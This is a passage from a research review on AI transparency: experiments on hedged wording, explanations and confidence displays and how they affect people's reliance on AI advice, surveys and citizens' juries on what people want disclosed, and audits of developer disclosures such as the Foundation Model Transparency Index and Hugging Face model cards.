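For the impersonal hedge, the figure is about 57%. If the effects stayed the same, a chatbot that was right 90% of the time would make decisions slightly worse by hedging every answer, but could improve them by hedging only its doubtful ones. The figures are rough because the analysis was exploratory and the formula weights both kinds of mistake equally, although a hospital, for example, might accept many needless appointments to prevent one missed emergency.

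Microsoft's design guidance includes first-person hedges such as "I am 60% confident that…". Microsoft also warns that measures against over-reliance can backfire, and tells designers to test them with their users. Kim and colleagues, most of whom worked at Microsoft, advise regulators against blanket requirements for such wording until there is more research. Their results support this advice, since the same rule would probably accept either "it's not clear" or "I'm not sure".

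The strength of the wording matters as well. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer introduced by different phrases, in a simulated trivia task:

| Phrase before the answer | Relied on it |
| --- | --- |
| "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's" | 0% |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I am sure it's" | 84% |
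| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

Every figure is a multiple of 4%, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may be due to chance. The gap between "not sure" and "pretty sure" is too large to dismiss as chance. "Not sure" led almost everyone to reject the answer, but people in the medical experiment still agreed with 73% of the answers that had a first-person hedge. Those hedges came before a full answer with linked sources, which gave people other reasons to accept it.

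### What readers take from a long explanation

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared a model's confidence in its answers with people's confidence in them. The 301 participants in their two main experiments each saw 40 questions, with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. Participants couldn't see the model's confidence, which the researchers calculated from its token probabilities.

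One measure was how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. If someone picks one right and one wrong answer at random, how often does the right one have the higher confidence? Guessing would give 50%. In the first experiment, the results were:

| Model and questions | Model's own confidence | People reading its usual explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5, multiple-choice exam questions | 75% | 59% |
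| PaLM 2, multiple-choice exam questions | 75% | 60% |
| GPT-4o, short trivia questions | 78% | 59% |

The models' probabilities therefore contained useful information that the explanations mostly did not convey. On the exam questions, people also overestimated how often the models were right.

In the second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the confidence stated at the start of each response (sure, somewhat sure or not sure) and the length of the explanation that followed (long, short or none). For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but they were no better at telling which answers were right. Across the three models, their score on the measure above was 54% with long explanations and 57% with none.

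A developer could comply with a rule that only requires an explanation by adding three paragraphs to every answer, and users would then trust the wrong answers more. Training may already push models towards longer explanations, since Steyvers and colleagues suggest that human raters prefer them.

Matching an answer's wording to the model's confidence worked better. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the judgements of answers whose wording happened to match, such as a low-confidence answer that included the words "not sure". In these judgements, people's confidence was closer to the models' real accuracy, and people distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than the first group had. A live test would be stronger evidence, because people who see matched wording throughout could learn to rely on it.

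### Showing people how the model works

The apartment experiments tested a popular argument for readable models, which is that people who can see how a model works will notice when it goes wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,800 participants in total. In the first, 1,250 people estimated apartment prices in New York, most of them with help from a model. The model used either two facts about each apartment or eight, and people saw either its full formula or only its predictions. The two-fact model was simple enough to work out by hand:

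price = a fixed amount + ($350,000 × bathrooms) + ($1,000 × square feet)

The formula leaves out the number of bedrooms, which is an obvious flaw. The researchers exploited this by inventing a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, for which the model's price was far too high.

People who saw the simple formula were better at predicting the model's price for a new apartment. But for ordinary apartments, they followed their model's prices no more closely than people with the hidden eight-fact model followed theirs, even though following them exactly would have made their own estimates more accurate. For the apartment with three bathrooms, people who could see a formula stayed closer to the model's overly high price than people who could not.

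The published test statistics imply that this last effect was about 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.3 in the second, which repeated the first with lower prices. A standard deviation measures how much people's answers vary, and researchers usually call an effect of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. The effect did not appear in the third experiment, where people estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, which may have made them look at the apartment first.

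Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula had overloaded people with information, so they had not noticed the strange apartments' unusual combinations of bedrooms and bathrooms. To test this, they ran a fourth experiment in which half of the 800 participants saw a red message pointing out the unusual combination on those apartments. Without the message, people who saw the formula were again worse at correcting the price, by nearly 0.4 standard deviations. With the message, they did not differ significantly from people who had not seen the formula, and people generally moved further from the model's bad prediction.

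That message is a disclosure of knowledge limits for a single input. It helped people catch the error more than the complete, accurate formula did. However, the researchers knew where to put the message because they had chosen the unusual apartments themselves, whereas a real system would have to detect such cases.

Bansal and colleagues tested explanations of single answers, using an AI about as accurate as the people it was helping. Participants judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive, or answered 20 questions from a law school entrance exam. One group worked alone, another saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words that supported the answer. Each group had about 100 people.

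For beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%, better than either alone. Highlighting the words that supported the answer gave 88% accuracy, which was not significantly different. On beer reviews and exam questions, these one-sided explanations tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the effects roughly cancelled out.

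When the AI was unsure, a version that also argued for the second-best answer made people less inclined to agree with the AI. Their final accuracy did not significantly improve, perhaps because they found it easier to doubt the AI's answer than to find a better one.

Many earlier studies had found that explanations improve decisions, but Bansal and colleagues noticed that the AI in those studies was usually far more accurate than the people. In one study, people working alone spotted fake hotel reviews 51% of the time, while the AI did so 87% of the time. People with the AI and its explanations reached 75%, so they would have done better by accepting every answer the AI gave. When an AI is that much more accurate than people, anything that persuades them to agree with it will raise their accuracy, even a false explanation.

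### Several kinds of information at once

The experiments on army robots and drones are more encouraging. *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) tested displays based on the three-level model that Chen and others had proposed for supervising agents. Participants directed a group of unmanned vehicles, and for each mission an agent recommended one of two plans. Each participant completed eight missions with each display, and the agent's recommendation was wrong in three of the eight.

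The basic display showed only the plans. The next added the agent's reasons, such as a vehicle's speed, and the fullest also showed what it was uncertain about, for example how fog would affect that speed. The last column below weights the two rates by five right recommendations and three wrong ones:

| Display | Accepted right advice | Rejected wrong advice | Right decisions overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
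| Plans only | 76% | 55% | 68% |
| Plans and reasons | 87% | 67% | 80% |
| Plans, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 86% |

Accepting every recommendation would have given 62.5%. The reasons helped people accept good advice and reject bad advice, while the uncertainty mainly helped them reject bad advice. Response times and workload did not rise.

Disclosing more information does not always improve users' decisions. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (2017), Wright, Chen and colleagues studied people guiding a convoy while an agent sometimes recommended changing the route. Participants accepted fewer wrong recommendations when the agent gave a reason, such as dense fog in the area. When it also showed how old the fog report was, most of this benefit disappeared. The report's age was relevant, but participants may not have known how to interpret it.

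*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) tested an explanation combined with a statement of confidence, as many schemes recommend. In the experiment, 131 students each completed 200 missions, choosing between two unmanned vehicles with advice from a system that was right 75% of the time. Everyone used both a basic display and a fuller one that showed how the system had scored each vehicle. About half also saw whether the system was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, and learned in training that these meant 90% and 60% confidence.

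The fuller display increased acceptance of correct advice by about 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations. It also led to faster decisions and higher trust, but people rejected wrong advice no more often than before. Participants could have found the errors in the charts. For instance, if the system had overlooked rain on a vehicle's route, the rain symbol was missing from its chart. Participants apparently did not check the charts closely enough to benefit.

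The confidence labels had no overall effect on accuracy, workload or trust with either display, but people did use them. When the system was only somewhat confident, they took longer and rejected more of its advice, both wrong and right. Advice that is 60% reliable is still better than a coin toss, so a warning helps only if the person can then tell whether a particular recommendation is wrong.

The same paper describes McGuirl and Sarter's earlier study of pilots, in which low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time, so pilots could do well by doing the opposite of what it recommended. Developers therefore can't assume that a confidence label will have the same effect at every level of reliability.

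Mercado and colleagues' uncertainty display may have worked better because it specified what was uncertain. An operator can learn what to think about from "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed" but not from "somewhat confident." The agent's mistakes also arose because its plan left out information it didn't have, such as new intelligence. Participants had received that information themselves, so they had a way to catch the mistakes.

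### Documents and standing warnings

A model card or a notice that "AI can make mistakes" is much cheaper to produce than a live warning. None of the experiments above compared people who were given a model card or general notice with people who weren't, so they don't measure the effect of either. Some still help in judging what those effects could be.

A standing notice appears with both right and wrong answers, so unless it prompts a patient to check them, it can only change how cautious she is about all of them. In the experiment with 131 students, everyone learned in training that the system was "only reasonably reliable" and might not recommend the best plan. They still accepted some wrong advice, but the experiment had no unwarned group, so it can't show whether they would have accepted more without the warning.

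McGuirl and Sarter's study comes closer to comparing system-level with output-level disclosure. Pilots who saw the system's current confidence in each case were less likely to follow bad advice than pilots who saw only its overall reliability, the kind of figure a model card gives. This supports output-level disclosure for the person making each decision.

Overall reliability figures do affect users' decisions, though not always for the better. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* also describes a 2023 experiment in which Gegoff and colleagues told participants how reliable a system was before each block of missions. Participants who were given a high figure accepted more of the system's wrong advice, and a fuller display did not prevent this. Similarly, a patient told that a hospital chatbot is 95% accurate could be more likely to accept one of its wrong answers.

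These results provide little evidence on whether model cards help their main intended readers, such as hospital committees choosing a system. Researchers could test this by asking purchasing teams to choose among the same products, giving model cards to only some of the teams, and comparing how often each group avoids unsuitable products.

### Why the results differ

The number of possible answers explains part of the disagreement. Kim and colleagues asked yes-or-no questions, so anyone who doubted a wrong "yes" could answer "no". Steyvers and colleagues used exam questions with four options, and matched wording helped people recognise doubtful answers but not choose better ones. Participants picked the model's answer in 82% of cases. When they changed it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions.

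Whether people can easily check an answer matters at least as much. In the medical experiment, people could search the internet, and those who saw first-person hedges searched more often on the hedged questions. The students directing unmanned vehicles had 25 seconds per mission and no other source to check. A hedge about a drug interaction is probably more useful if it comes with a pharmacist's phone number.

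People who know enough about a subject can catch an AI's mistakes without a search. Bansal and colleagues found that most of the AI's mistakes on book reviews were easy for people to spot. On those mistakes, one-sided explanations raised accuracy by 5% compared with showing only the AI's confidence, whereas they lowered accuracy on its mistakes with beer reviews. This may be because people who had seen the AI make obvious errors stopped taking its reasons at face value.

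Steyvers and colleagues found that participants who expected to answer more than half the questions on a topic correctly were not significantly better at judging GPT-3.5's answers than those who expected to do worse.

Trained professionals may get more from detailed displays. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues tested 34 professional navigators with a system for avoiding collisions at sea. Van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports that showing the system's reasoning affected the navigators' situation awareness and performance, but not their mental workload. Navigators already know what a safe course looks like and can compare the system's reasoning with it, whereas most patients have no such standard for a diagnosis.

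Some apparent conflicts come from treating higher trust as success. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017) reports two studies in which operators' trust rose as displays became fuller, but stopped rising when the displays included information about uncertainty. That result would disappoint a company that wanted trust, but not one that wanted people to notice the agent's possible mistakes.

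### What short online studies cannot show

Most of the experiments with the public used paid online workers, who had little at stake. Kim and colleagues paid participants $5 for about 20 minutes, and the medical questions were not about the participants' own health. A frightened patient might check more carefully, or might readily accept the answer she hoped for. Inattentive workers are also difficult to screen out. Kim and colleagues excluded 252 of 656 responses under rules set in advance.

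The systems also made far more mistakes than a company would accept in a medical product. Kim and colleagues designed theirs to be wrong half the time. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions with a wide range of model confidence, and the models answered between 50% and 63% of them correctly. Such high error rates give researchers enough errors to study, but people become wary when they keep seeing errors.

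A patient whose chatbot has been right 50 times in a row might take its first hedge more seriously because it is rare, or scroll past it out of habit. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* recommends testing whether low-confidence labels would have a different effect if they were rarer.

Participants in these experiments also got feedback that users elsewhere may not get. Bansal and colleagues told participants after every review whether they had been right, and the students learned the result of every mission, so both groups could learn how far to trust the system. A patient who stays at home on a chatbot's advice and recovers may never find out whether the advice was good.

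The chatbot answers in these studies are also old. Copilot in Bing produced the medical answers in July 2023, and GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 wrote the explanations for the exam questions. Newer chatbots can ask the user questions, search the web and continue a conversation for an hour, so a user may see one hedge among dozens of confident statements. Mercado and colleagues' participants approved each plan before it was carried out, but someone who leaves an AI agent to work overnight can review a doubtful step only after the agent has taken it.

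Measures of reliance also don't apply to people who cannot accept or reject the advice. The freelance illustrator had no decision to make until after the bank used its model to refuse her application. A useful experiment for people in her position would be to send refused applicants different letters, some with a disclosure that the developer had tested the model only on salaried employees, and count how many in each group appealed and won.

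## Surveys and citizens' juries on what people want to be told

Regulators often decide which disclosures to require by asking people what they want to know, and the answers depend heavily on how the question is asked. When Smith and colleagues let people rate 13 kinds of information separately, every kind scored highly, because people could ask for one more without giving up another. People reveal more about their priorities when they have to choose between kinds of information.

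### The juries behind the British guidance

Before writing its guidance on explaining AI decisions, the ICO wanted to know how much the public valued an explanation. Its *Project explAIn Interim report* (2019) describes two citizens' juries that the ICO commissioned with a patient safety research centre in Manchester. In a citizens' jury, ordinary people spend several days hearing expert witnesses and discussing a policy question before they vote. The ICO preferred this to a survey because the subject was too complex for quick answers.

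The juries met in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019, with 18 people in each. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports that 451 people applied, and that 32 of the 36 jurors had answered an advert on a job website. The organisers aimed to match England's census on age, gender, ethnicity, education and employment, and turned away anyone with specialist knowledge. They also matched jurors' opinions to a national survey, so that 64% of jurors and 64% of survey respondents were uncomfortable with the idea of computers making more decisions without people. Each juror received £500 for the five days.

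One witness argued for accuracy and another for explanations, while others gave neutral accounts of the law and the technology. The jurors then considered four uses of AI: diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, shortlisting job applicants, and choosing offenders for a rehabilitation programme instead of prosecution. For each use they chose between three imaginary systems. A full explanation meant that someone could trace the system's reasoning from start to end, and a partial one named the important factors but not how they affected the result. The 36 jurors voted as follows:

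| System | Stroke | Kidney | Recruitment | Criminal justice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: 75% accurate, full explanation | 0 | 1 | 7 | 15 |
| B: 85% accurate, partial explanation | 5 | 2 | 20 | 13 |
| C: 95% accurate, no explanation | 31 | 33 | 9 | 8 |

In every 1,000 stroke cases, system A would make 250 mistakes and system C would make 50. Jurors saw little that a patient could do with an explanation. One juror compared a kidney match to winning the lottery, where you need to know that you won, "not which order the balls come up". A rejected job applicant, however, could use an explanation to improve or to challenge the decision. Jurors also cared less about accuracy in recruitment, because they doubted that a job always had one best candidate. In the criminal justice case, some jurors doubted that a computer could judge whether somebody would reoffend.

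The jurors' votes differed from what they said about how important explanations were. In the kidney case, 13 of them called an explanation very or fairly important, but only three voted to give up any accuracy to get one.

Thirty-six people are too few to give precise figures. Even if they had been a random sample, the 20 votes for system B in recruitment would be consistent with support from about 40% to 70% of the public. The two juries also disagreed on that case. Manchester's votes split evenly, with six for each system, while 14 of the 18 jurors in Coventry chose B.

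The witnesses may have influenced the results too. Jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and from a support worker at a stroke charity, but for recruitment they heard from agency staff, not from a rejected applicant. Van der Veer and colleagues acknowledge this difference.

Critics of the design told the ICO that it posed a false choice, because developers can often explain an accurate system. In discussions with the ICO, data scientists, executives and lawyers generally thought that cost was a bigger obstacle to explanation than technical difficulty. Some doubted that jurors would have given up explanations so readily if they had imagined being misdiagnosed. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports a result similar to the juries' health votes, but the survey also presented more accurate systems as often harder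 to explain.

Van der Veer and colleagues conclude that a law giving everyone an explanation in all circumstances might not serve people's interests. That is reasonable where a system that can be explained would be less accurate. They also point out that simple models are sometimes about as accurate as complex ones in health care, and in those cases patients don't have to choose between accuracy and an explanation.

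We learn almost nothing from the juries about whether people want to be told the limits of what a system knows. The ICO concedes that the jurors were not told how robust the systems were. In the stroke scenario, they might well have voted for a fourth system that was as accurate as C and gave no reasons, but flagged the cases it was unsure about for a doctor to check. No one asked the jurors what an explanation should contain, either. The ICO got the idea of listing types of explanation from the varied reasons the jurors gave, and that list became the six types in its guidance.

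### Where limitations come in the ranking

Smith and colleagues also made people choose, but between kinds of information. They ran their survey from October 2025 to April 2026 in 27 countries, although about two-thirds of the participants lived in the United States or South Africa. Everyone first saw a chatbot's answer about the location of the magnetic north pole and picked the three additions they would find most useful. Each group then had a case of its own. Users asked about a headache that had lasted four hours, policymakers asked about transparency standards, and people who build AI products compared models for a customer chatbot. These are the percentages who picked each of the main items:

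| Information | North pole (everyone) | Headache (users) | Standards (policymakers) | Choosing a model (builders) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sources | 64% | 74% | 73% | 43% |
| Explanation | 74% | 66% | 54% | 55% |
| Confidence | 48% | 39% | 45% | 48% |
| Limits on use | 14% | 44% | 18% | 38% |
| Training data | 20% | 22% | 20% | 31% |
| Privacy | 18% | 11% | 12% | 19% |
| System prompt | 17% | 9% | 18% | Not offered |
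| Notice that AI wrote the text | 14% | 7% | 18% | Not offered |
| Public documentation | 6% | 6% | 11% | 12% |
| **Rank of limits on use** | Joint 7th | 3rd | Joint 5th | 4th |

People therefore rank statements of limits low for trivia and fairly high when a mistake could hurt someone. The wording probably explains part of the difference. In the headache case, the statement of limits included advice to consult a medical professional, which is useful in itself. In the north pole case, it said the system was for "educational study support".

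The table may also understate interest in knowledge limits. The "explanation" of the north pole answer included a warning that the chatbot's data ended in 2024 and might be out of date. The "explanation" of the headache answer included a warning that the list of causes might be incomplete or wrong. The item called "limits" covered only what the system was for, and some people who chose an explanation may have wanted those warnings.

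The builders' column is the closest thing here to a survey of business customers. When respondents had to choose a model, 77% picked at least one item about how developers build, test or oversee it, compared with 56% when they had to judge an answer. But they weren't spending money or signing a contract, and a hospital or bank might have different priorities.

Asked which two things matter most when they use AI, about a third of policymakers chose knowing that AI produced the output, compared with 13% to 15% of users and builders. Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires developers to disclose this, though few users or builders chose it. Users cared more about whether the output was true.

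Smith and colleagues also looked for information that people wanted but thought they lacked. They converted each average rating to a scale of 100 and subtracted the percentage of people who said that their AI tool provided it:

gap = 25 × (rating − 1) − percentage who say they have it

If users rated a feature 4.2, which converts to 80, and 25% said they had it, the gap would be 80 − 25 = 55 points. Smith and colleagues report their widest gap, also 55 points, for confidence statements among users. Among builders and policymakers, the gap for these statements was about 30. The size of a gap means little in itself, because the formula subtracts a percentage of people from a rating. The gap also reflects what people have noticed rather than what developers provide. For instance, 121 of the 400 participants couldn't say whether independent audits were available, and the calculation left them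 out.

### Users' views on system prompts

A system prompt can tell a hospital's chatbot to refuse questions about tax, or to send anyone with chest pain to an emergency room. Users usually can't see these instructions, and many developers tell their models not to reveal them. In *Who Controls the Conversation?*, Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026) surveyed 109 English-speaking adults in 19 countries, more than half of them in Britain or the United States. Participants first saw examples from real prompts by Anthropic and xAI.

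In the survey, 68% definitely wanted some disclosure of system prompts, 21% said it depended on the situation, and 11% didn't want any. Those who said it depended mentioned medical, legal and financial advice, or times when a chatbot had refused a harmless request.

Participants could choose any of ten reasons for disclosure. Trust was the most common, at 74%, followed by capabilities and limitations at about 62% each. These labels are slightly misleading, because "limitations" meant what the developer had restricted the chatbot from doing, while "capabilities" meant what it "can and cannot reliably do", which is closer to knowledge limits. A system prompt is a poor source of information about capabilities in this sense, because it mostly records what a developer wants a model to do, and Neumann and colleagues note that models don't always follow their prompts.

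People wanted different amounts of detail at different moments. Participants most often chose a person's first use of a chatbot as a time for disclosure (60%), followed by system updates and a settings page (55% each). When they then picked a format for each moment they had chosen, they picked the full text 27% of the time and a summary 23% of the time. People most often wanted the full text in the settings and a summary at the start of a new chat.

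About 73% of participants also accepted that attackers could use a published prompt to get around safeguards, and 57% accepted that it could help people misuse the system. Far fewer worried about the company's brand or legal liability. Most still wanted disclosure, but the researchers did not ask how much extra risk they would accept in return for the full text. A summary might satisfy many of them at less risk. Neumann and colleagues suggest a short guide for everyone, with details in the settings.

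Demand for the system prompt also looks weaker when users have to choose between it and other information. Of the users Smith and colleagues asked about a headache, only 9% included the system prompt in their three choices.

### What clinicians and patients ask for

Doctors seem to disagree with the jurors about explanations in health care. Van der Veer and colleagues cite a survey of 170 physicians in which 88% preferred an explainable system, although they didn't have to give up any accuracy for it. In *Differences in technical and clinical perspectives on AI validation in cancer imaging* (2025), most of the 19 clinicians surveyed put explainability first among the things that would make them trust a system, ahead of large datasets. Unlike patients, doctors may have to answer for a decision, which gives them another reason to want explanations.

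Clinicians may mean something quite modest by an explanation. Only three of the 20 people interviewed for *Clinician perspectives on explainability in AI-driven closed-loop neurotechnology* (2025) showed spontaneous interest in formal tools, such as rankings of the factors behind a prediction. The clinicians wanted enough information to use a system safely, without unnecessary complexity.

For *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Mingels, Piehl and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight Dutch clinicians and eight people who develop or introduce medical AI. Most of them wanted to compare the patient in front of them with the patients in the training data. They asked where the data came from, how many patients it covered and whom the developers had left out. These questions are about the limits of what a system knows, though survey designers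 would probably classify them as questions about training data.

The interviewers also showed everyone three documents about the same model. The model card was the least popular. Participants preferred the first page of Model Facts, a summary based on drug labels, but wanted it to include the number of patients and the exclusion criteria. Everyone saw the documents in the same order, which may have affected their opinions.

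The two groups disagreed about what a system should do at its limits. Some of the AI experts wanted software to block predictions for patients outside its scope, much as NIST's knowledge limits principle would require. Some clinicians wanted to decide for themselves. One pointed out that a patient of 72 may be fitter than that age suggests. On the other side, Mingels and colleagues describe a Dutch tool for estimating the risk that breast cancer will return after treatment. People had used it to help choose the first treatment, which led to inadequate recommendations. Software that blocks these predictions by default, but lets a doctor override it and record a reason, would partly meet both concerns.

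*Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI* (2026) lists eight questions for companies selling medical AI, compiled from European interviews. The tool's limitations come seventh and its potential misuse eighth, after its purpose, benefits, performance, data, validation and reasons. The order isn't a measured ranking, and it makes sense for a buyer to ask what a tool is for before asking where it fails.

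Patients in *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence* (2025) wanted to know a tool's name, function, purpose and maker. One thought that knowing how reliable a company was would help them judge whether its software was accurate. *Radiology artificial intelligence for prioritized imaging and diagnosis of lung cancer* (2026) reports interviews in Northern Ireland in which clinicians and members of the public both wanted clear performance figures. The public were willing to trust clinicians' use of the tool as long as a person oversaw it, so they might be satisfied with a disclosure that their doctor had read.

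### Whether people would read what they ask for

None of these studies recorded whether people opened the information in ordinary use. The Dutch clinicians expected their colleagues to ignore references and disclaimers, and worried that frequent pop-ups would go unread. More than half of the people who chose a time for seeing system prompts wanted them on a settings page. But Neumann and colleagues cite research that most users never change their default settings, so many may never look there. The dispute over model cards in American hospital software also left open whether people would read them. Information may not help people even when they read and like it, as with the highlighted phrases in the beer reviews.

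People may need information even if they rank it low. The freelance illustrator probably wouldn't ask whether a lending model's developer had tested it on freelancers, because she would have no reason to suspect a problem. Mingels and colleagues interviewed AI experts partly because many clinicians knew too little about AI to say what they needed. Smith and colleagues warn against using ordinary users' low awareness of model cards to justify publishing less, since the same facts might be useful in a form that people could find and understand.

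For less than the cost of another survey, a deployer could find out what people want to be told. It could put the sources, the system's limits and the system prompt one click away from each answer, record which ones people open, and check whether those who open them go on to question the answer.

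## Audits of what developers publish and whether it is true

A disclosure can help people only if a developer publishes it and it is true. Researchers have counted what developers publish, in a regular index of large companies and in a study of more than 30,000 model cards. Far fewer people have checked whether the statements are true, and two of the clearest checks came from regulators.

### How the Foundation Model Transparency Index works

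Since 2023, researchers at Stanford and other American universities have scored large AI developers in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. A foundation model is much the same as what EU law calls a general-purpose model. The index has 100 indicators, each a question about whether a company has published something, such as its terms of use. A sufficient answer earns one point, and there are no half points. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, divide the indicators into three domains:

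| Domain | Indicators | Subjects | Average points in 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Upstream | 34 | Training data, computing power, energy, cost | 9.2 |
| Model | 30 | Properties, capabilities, risks, release | 13.8 |
| Downstream | 36 | Use, policies, monitoring after release, accountability | 17.8 |

For the 2025 edition, the researchers asked 23 companies to report on their flagship models. Seven agreed, and the researchers wrote reports on six other companies from public documents. Two researchers then independently scored every indicator. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the rest by discussion.

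Each company then saw its provisional score and could contest it, clarify its answers or disclose more. This stage raised the average score by almost 10 points, and AI21 Labs gained 19. Part of a company's score therefore depends on how much effort it puts into the exercise. The seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, and the other six averaged 25. Wan and colleagues suggest this gap arose because companies that took part released information nobody else could have found, and because those that stayed out may be more secretive in general.

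The researchers also had an AI agent search for information on the six companies that sent no report. On average, it found relevant material that the researchers had missed on 13 indicators per company, and it missed material they had found on eight. A hospital's purchasing staff would probably overlook more than these specialists did, so some published information is effectively unavailable to them.

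A developer can earn a transparency point without giving readers all the information it covers. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1*, describe their scoring as generous because they usually rounded half points up. In the 2025 edition, a developer that didn't know a figure, such as the energy its cloud supplier used, could earn the point by honestly saying so and naming the supplier, even though readers still didn't get the figure.

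### Why the average rose and fell

| Edition | Companies or groups scored | Average | Highest | Lowest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 (Meta) | 12 (Amazon) |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 (BigCode, Hugging Face and ServiceNow, scored together) | 33 (Adept) |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 (IBM) | 14 (xAI and Midjourney) |

Much of the rise in 2024 came from a change of method. In 2023 the researchers searched for public information themselves, but in 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, which could include unpublished information. Bommasani and colleagues calculate that this new information added 14.2 points to the average. Without it, the average would have been about 44.

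Stanford announced the 2025 results under the headline *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). The 17-point fall in the average exaggerates the decline, because the researchers scored different companies each time. Nine companies were in both editions, and their average fell from about 55 to 49:

| Company | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IBM | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | 56 | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 |
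| Anthropic | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 |

The rest of the fall came from a change in which companies were scored. Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Midjourney joined the index with an average score of 21.5, and the group with the top score in 2024 was no longer included.

Even the six-point fall is hard to interpret, because only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same in 2025. Wan and colleagues wrote 55 new ones and made the other 36 by altering, splitting or merging earlier ones. Several became stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point with almost any clear description of what its model could do, but it now has to list the abilities it specifically trained for after pre-training.

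Comparing answers to the same question gives better evidence of a decline. In 2024, AI21 Labs said it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens, and OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power. Neither company answered the same question in 2025. Meta published a technical report for Llama 2 that described the behaviour it prohibited, but published none for Llama 4. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

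### What the index leaves out about knowledge limits

The first two editions had a separate group of indicators for limitations. In 2025, Wan and colleagues merged it with the groups for risks and trustworthiness into one group called "risks". Its five indicators cover which risks the developer considered, whether it evaluated them before release, whether outsiders could repeat the evaluation, which outside bodies examined the model before release, and whom the developer hired to evaluate risks.

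A developer can earn all five points without disclosing the limits of its model's knowledge. IBM did, and its answer on risk evaluation gives scores for explicit content, deception, discrimination, harmful information, violence, substance abuse and leaks of personal information. These may help a hospital that worries about abusive output, but they don't show how often the model gets a dose wrong.

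The merger also makes it impossible to track disclosure of limitations over time. Companies earned 32% of the available points for risks in 2025, but that figure doesn't show whether they had become more or less open about limitations. None of the 100 indicators mentions calibration, abstention or a training cutoff in its title or short definition. Whether a company publishes cutoff dates therefore doesn't affect its score in the index, so Anthropic gets no credit for publishing two for each model.

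Some indicators in other groups do bear on knowledge limits. Two cover the mix of languages and the mix of subjects in the training data, which a Finnish company building a hospital chatbot would want to know. The published scores imply that at most two of the 13 companies, IBM and Writer, disclosed either.

Every company except Midjourney published test results under "capabilities", which also give some information about errors. But only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. A model may have memorised the answers to questions it saw in training, so if it scores 90% on a medical exam that was in its training data, a hospital can't assume it will do as well on new patients.

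The next edition could restore a separate group for knowledge limits without becoming much longer. That group might cover error rates by subject, important uses the developer has not tested, and a measured training cutoff.

### What model cards contain

The index covers only the flagship models of large companies. Thousands of smaller developers publish models on Hugging Face, a website where anyone can download them. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, examined all 74,970 models on the site in October 2022. Of these, 32,111 had a model card, or 43%, but they accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers used keywords to detect which sections each card contained:

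| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Only about 7% of all the models, including those without a card, had a limitations section. Popular models were more likely to have one, but most of their cards still lacked it. The share of cards with a limitations section was also falling, while the share with a training section was rising.

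A model card can include a section without giving useful information in it. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 89% of the limitations sections contained a disclaimer, such as a statement that the model was not for clinical diagnosis, but only about half discussed the limits of the training data, and about half discussed the limits of the model. A disclaimer may protect the developer without showing a deployer which cases the model handles badly. Evaluation sections mostly gave a single result for the whole test set, although "Model Cards for Model Reporting", which introduced the model card, recommended separate results for different groups.

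These figures predate ChatGPT, and a keyword search can't measure quality. In *Model Cards Revisited*, Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025) read ten cards closely and compared them with 43 requirements they drew from ethical guidelines and documentation schemes. They picked five at random from cards that earlier studies praised, and five from the 30 models trending on Hugging Face in early 2025.

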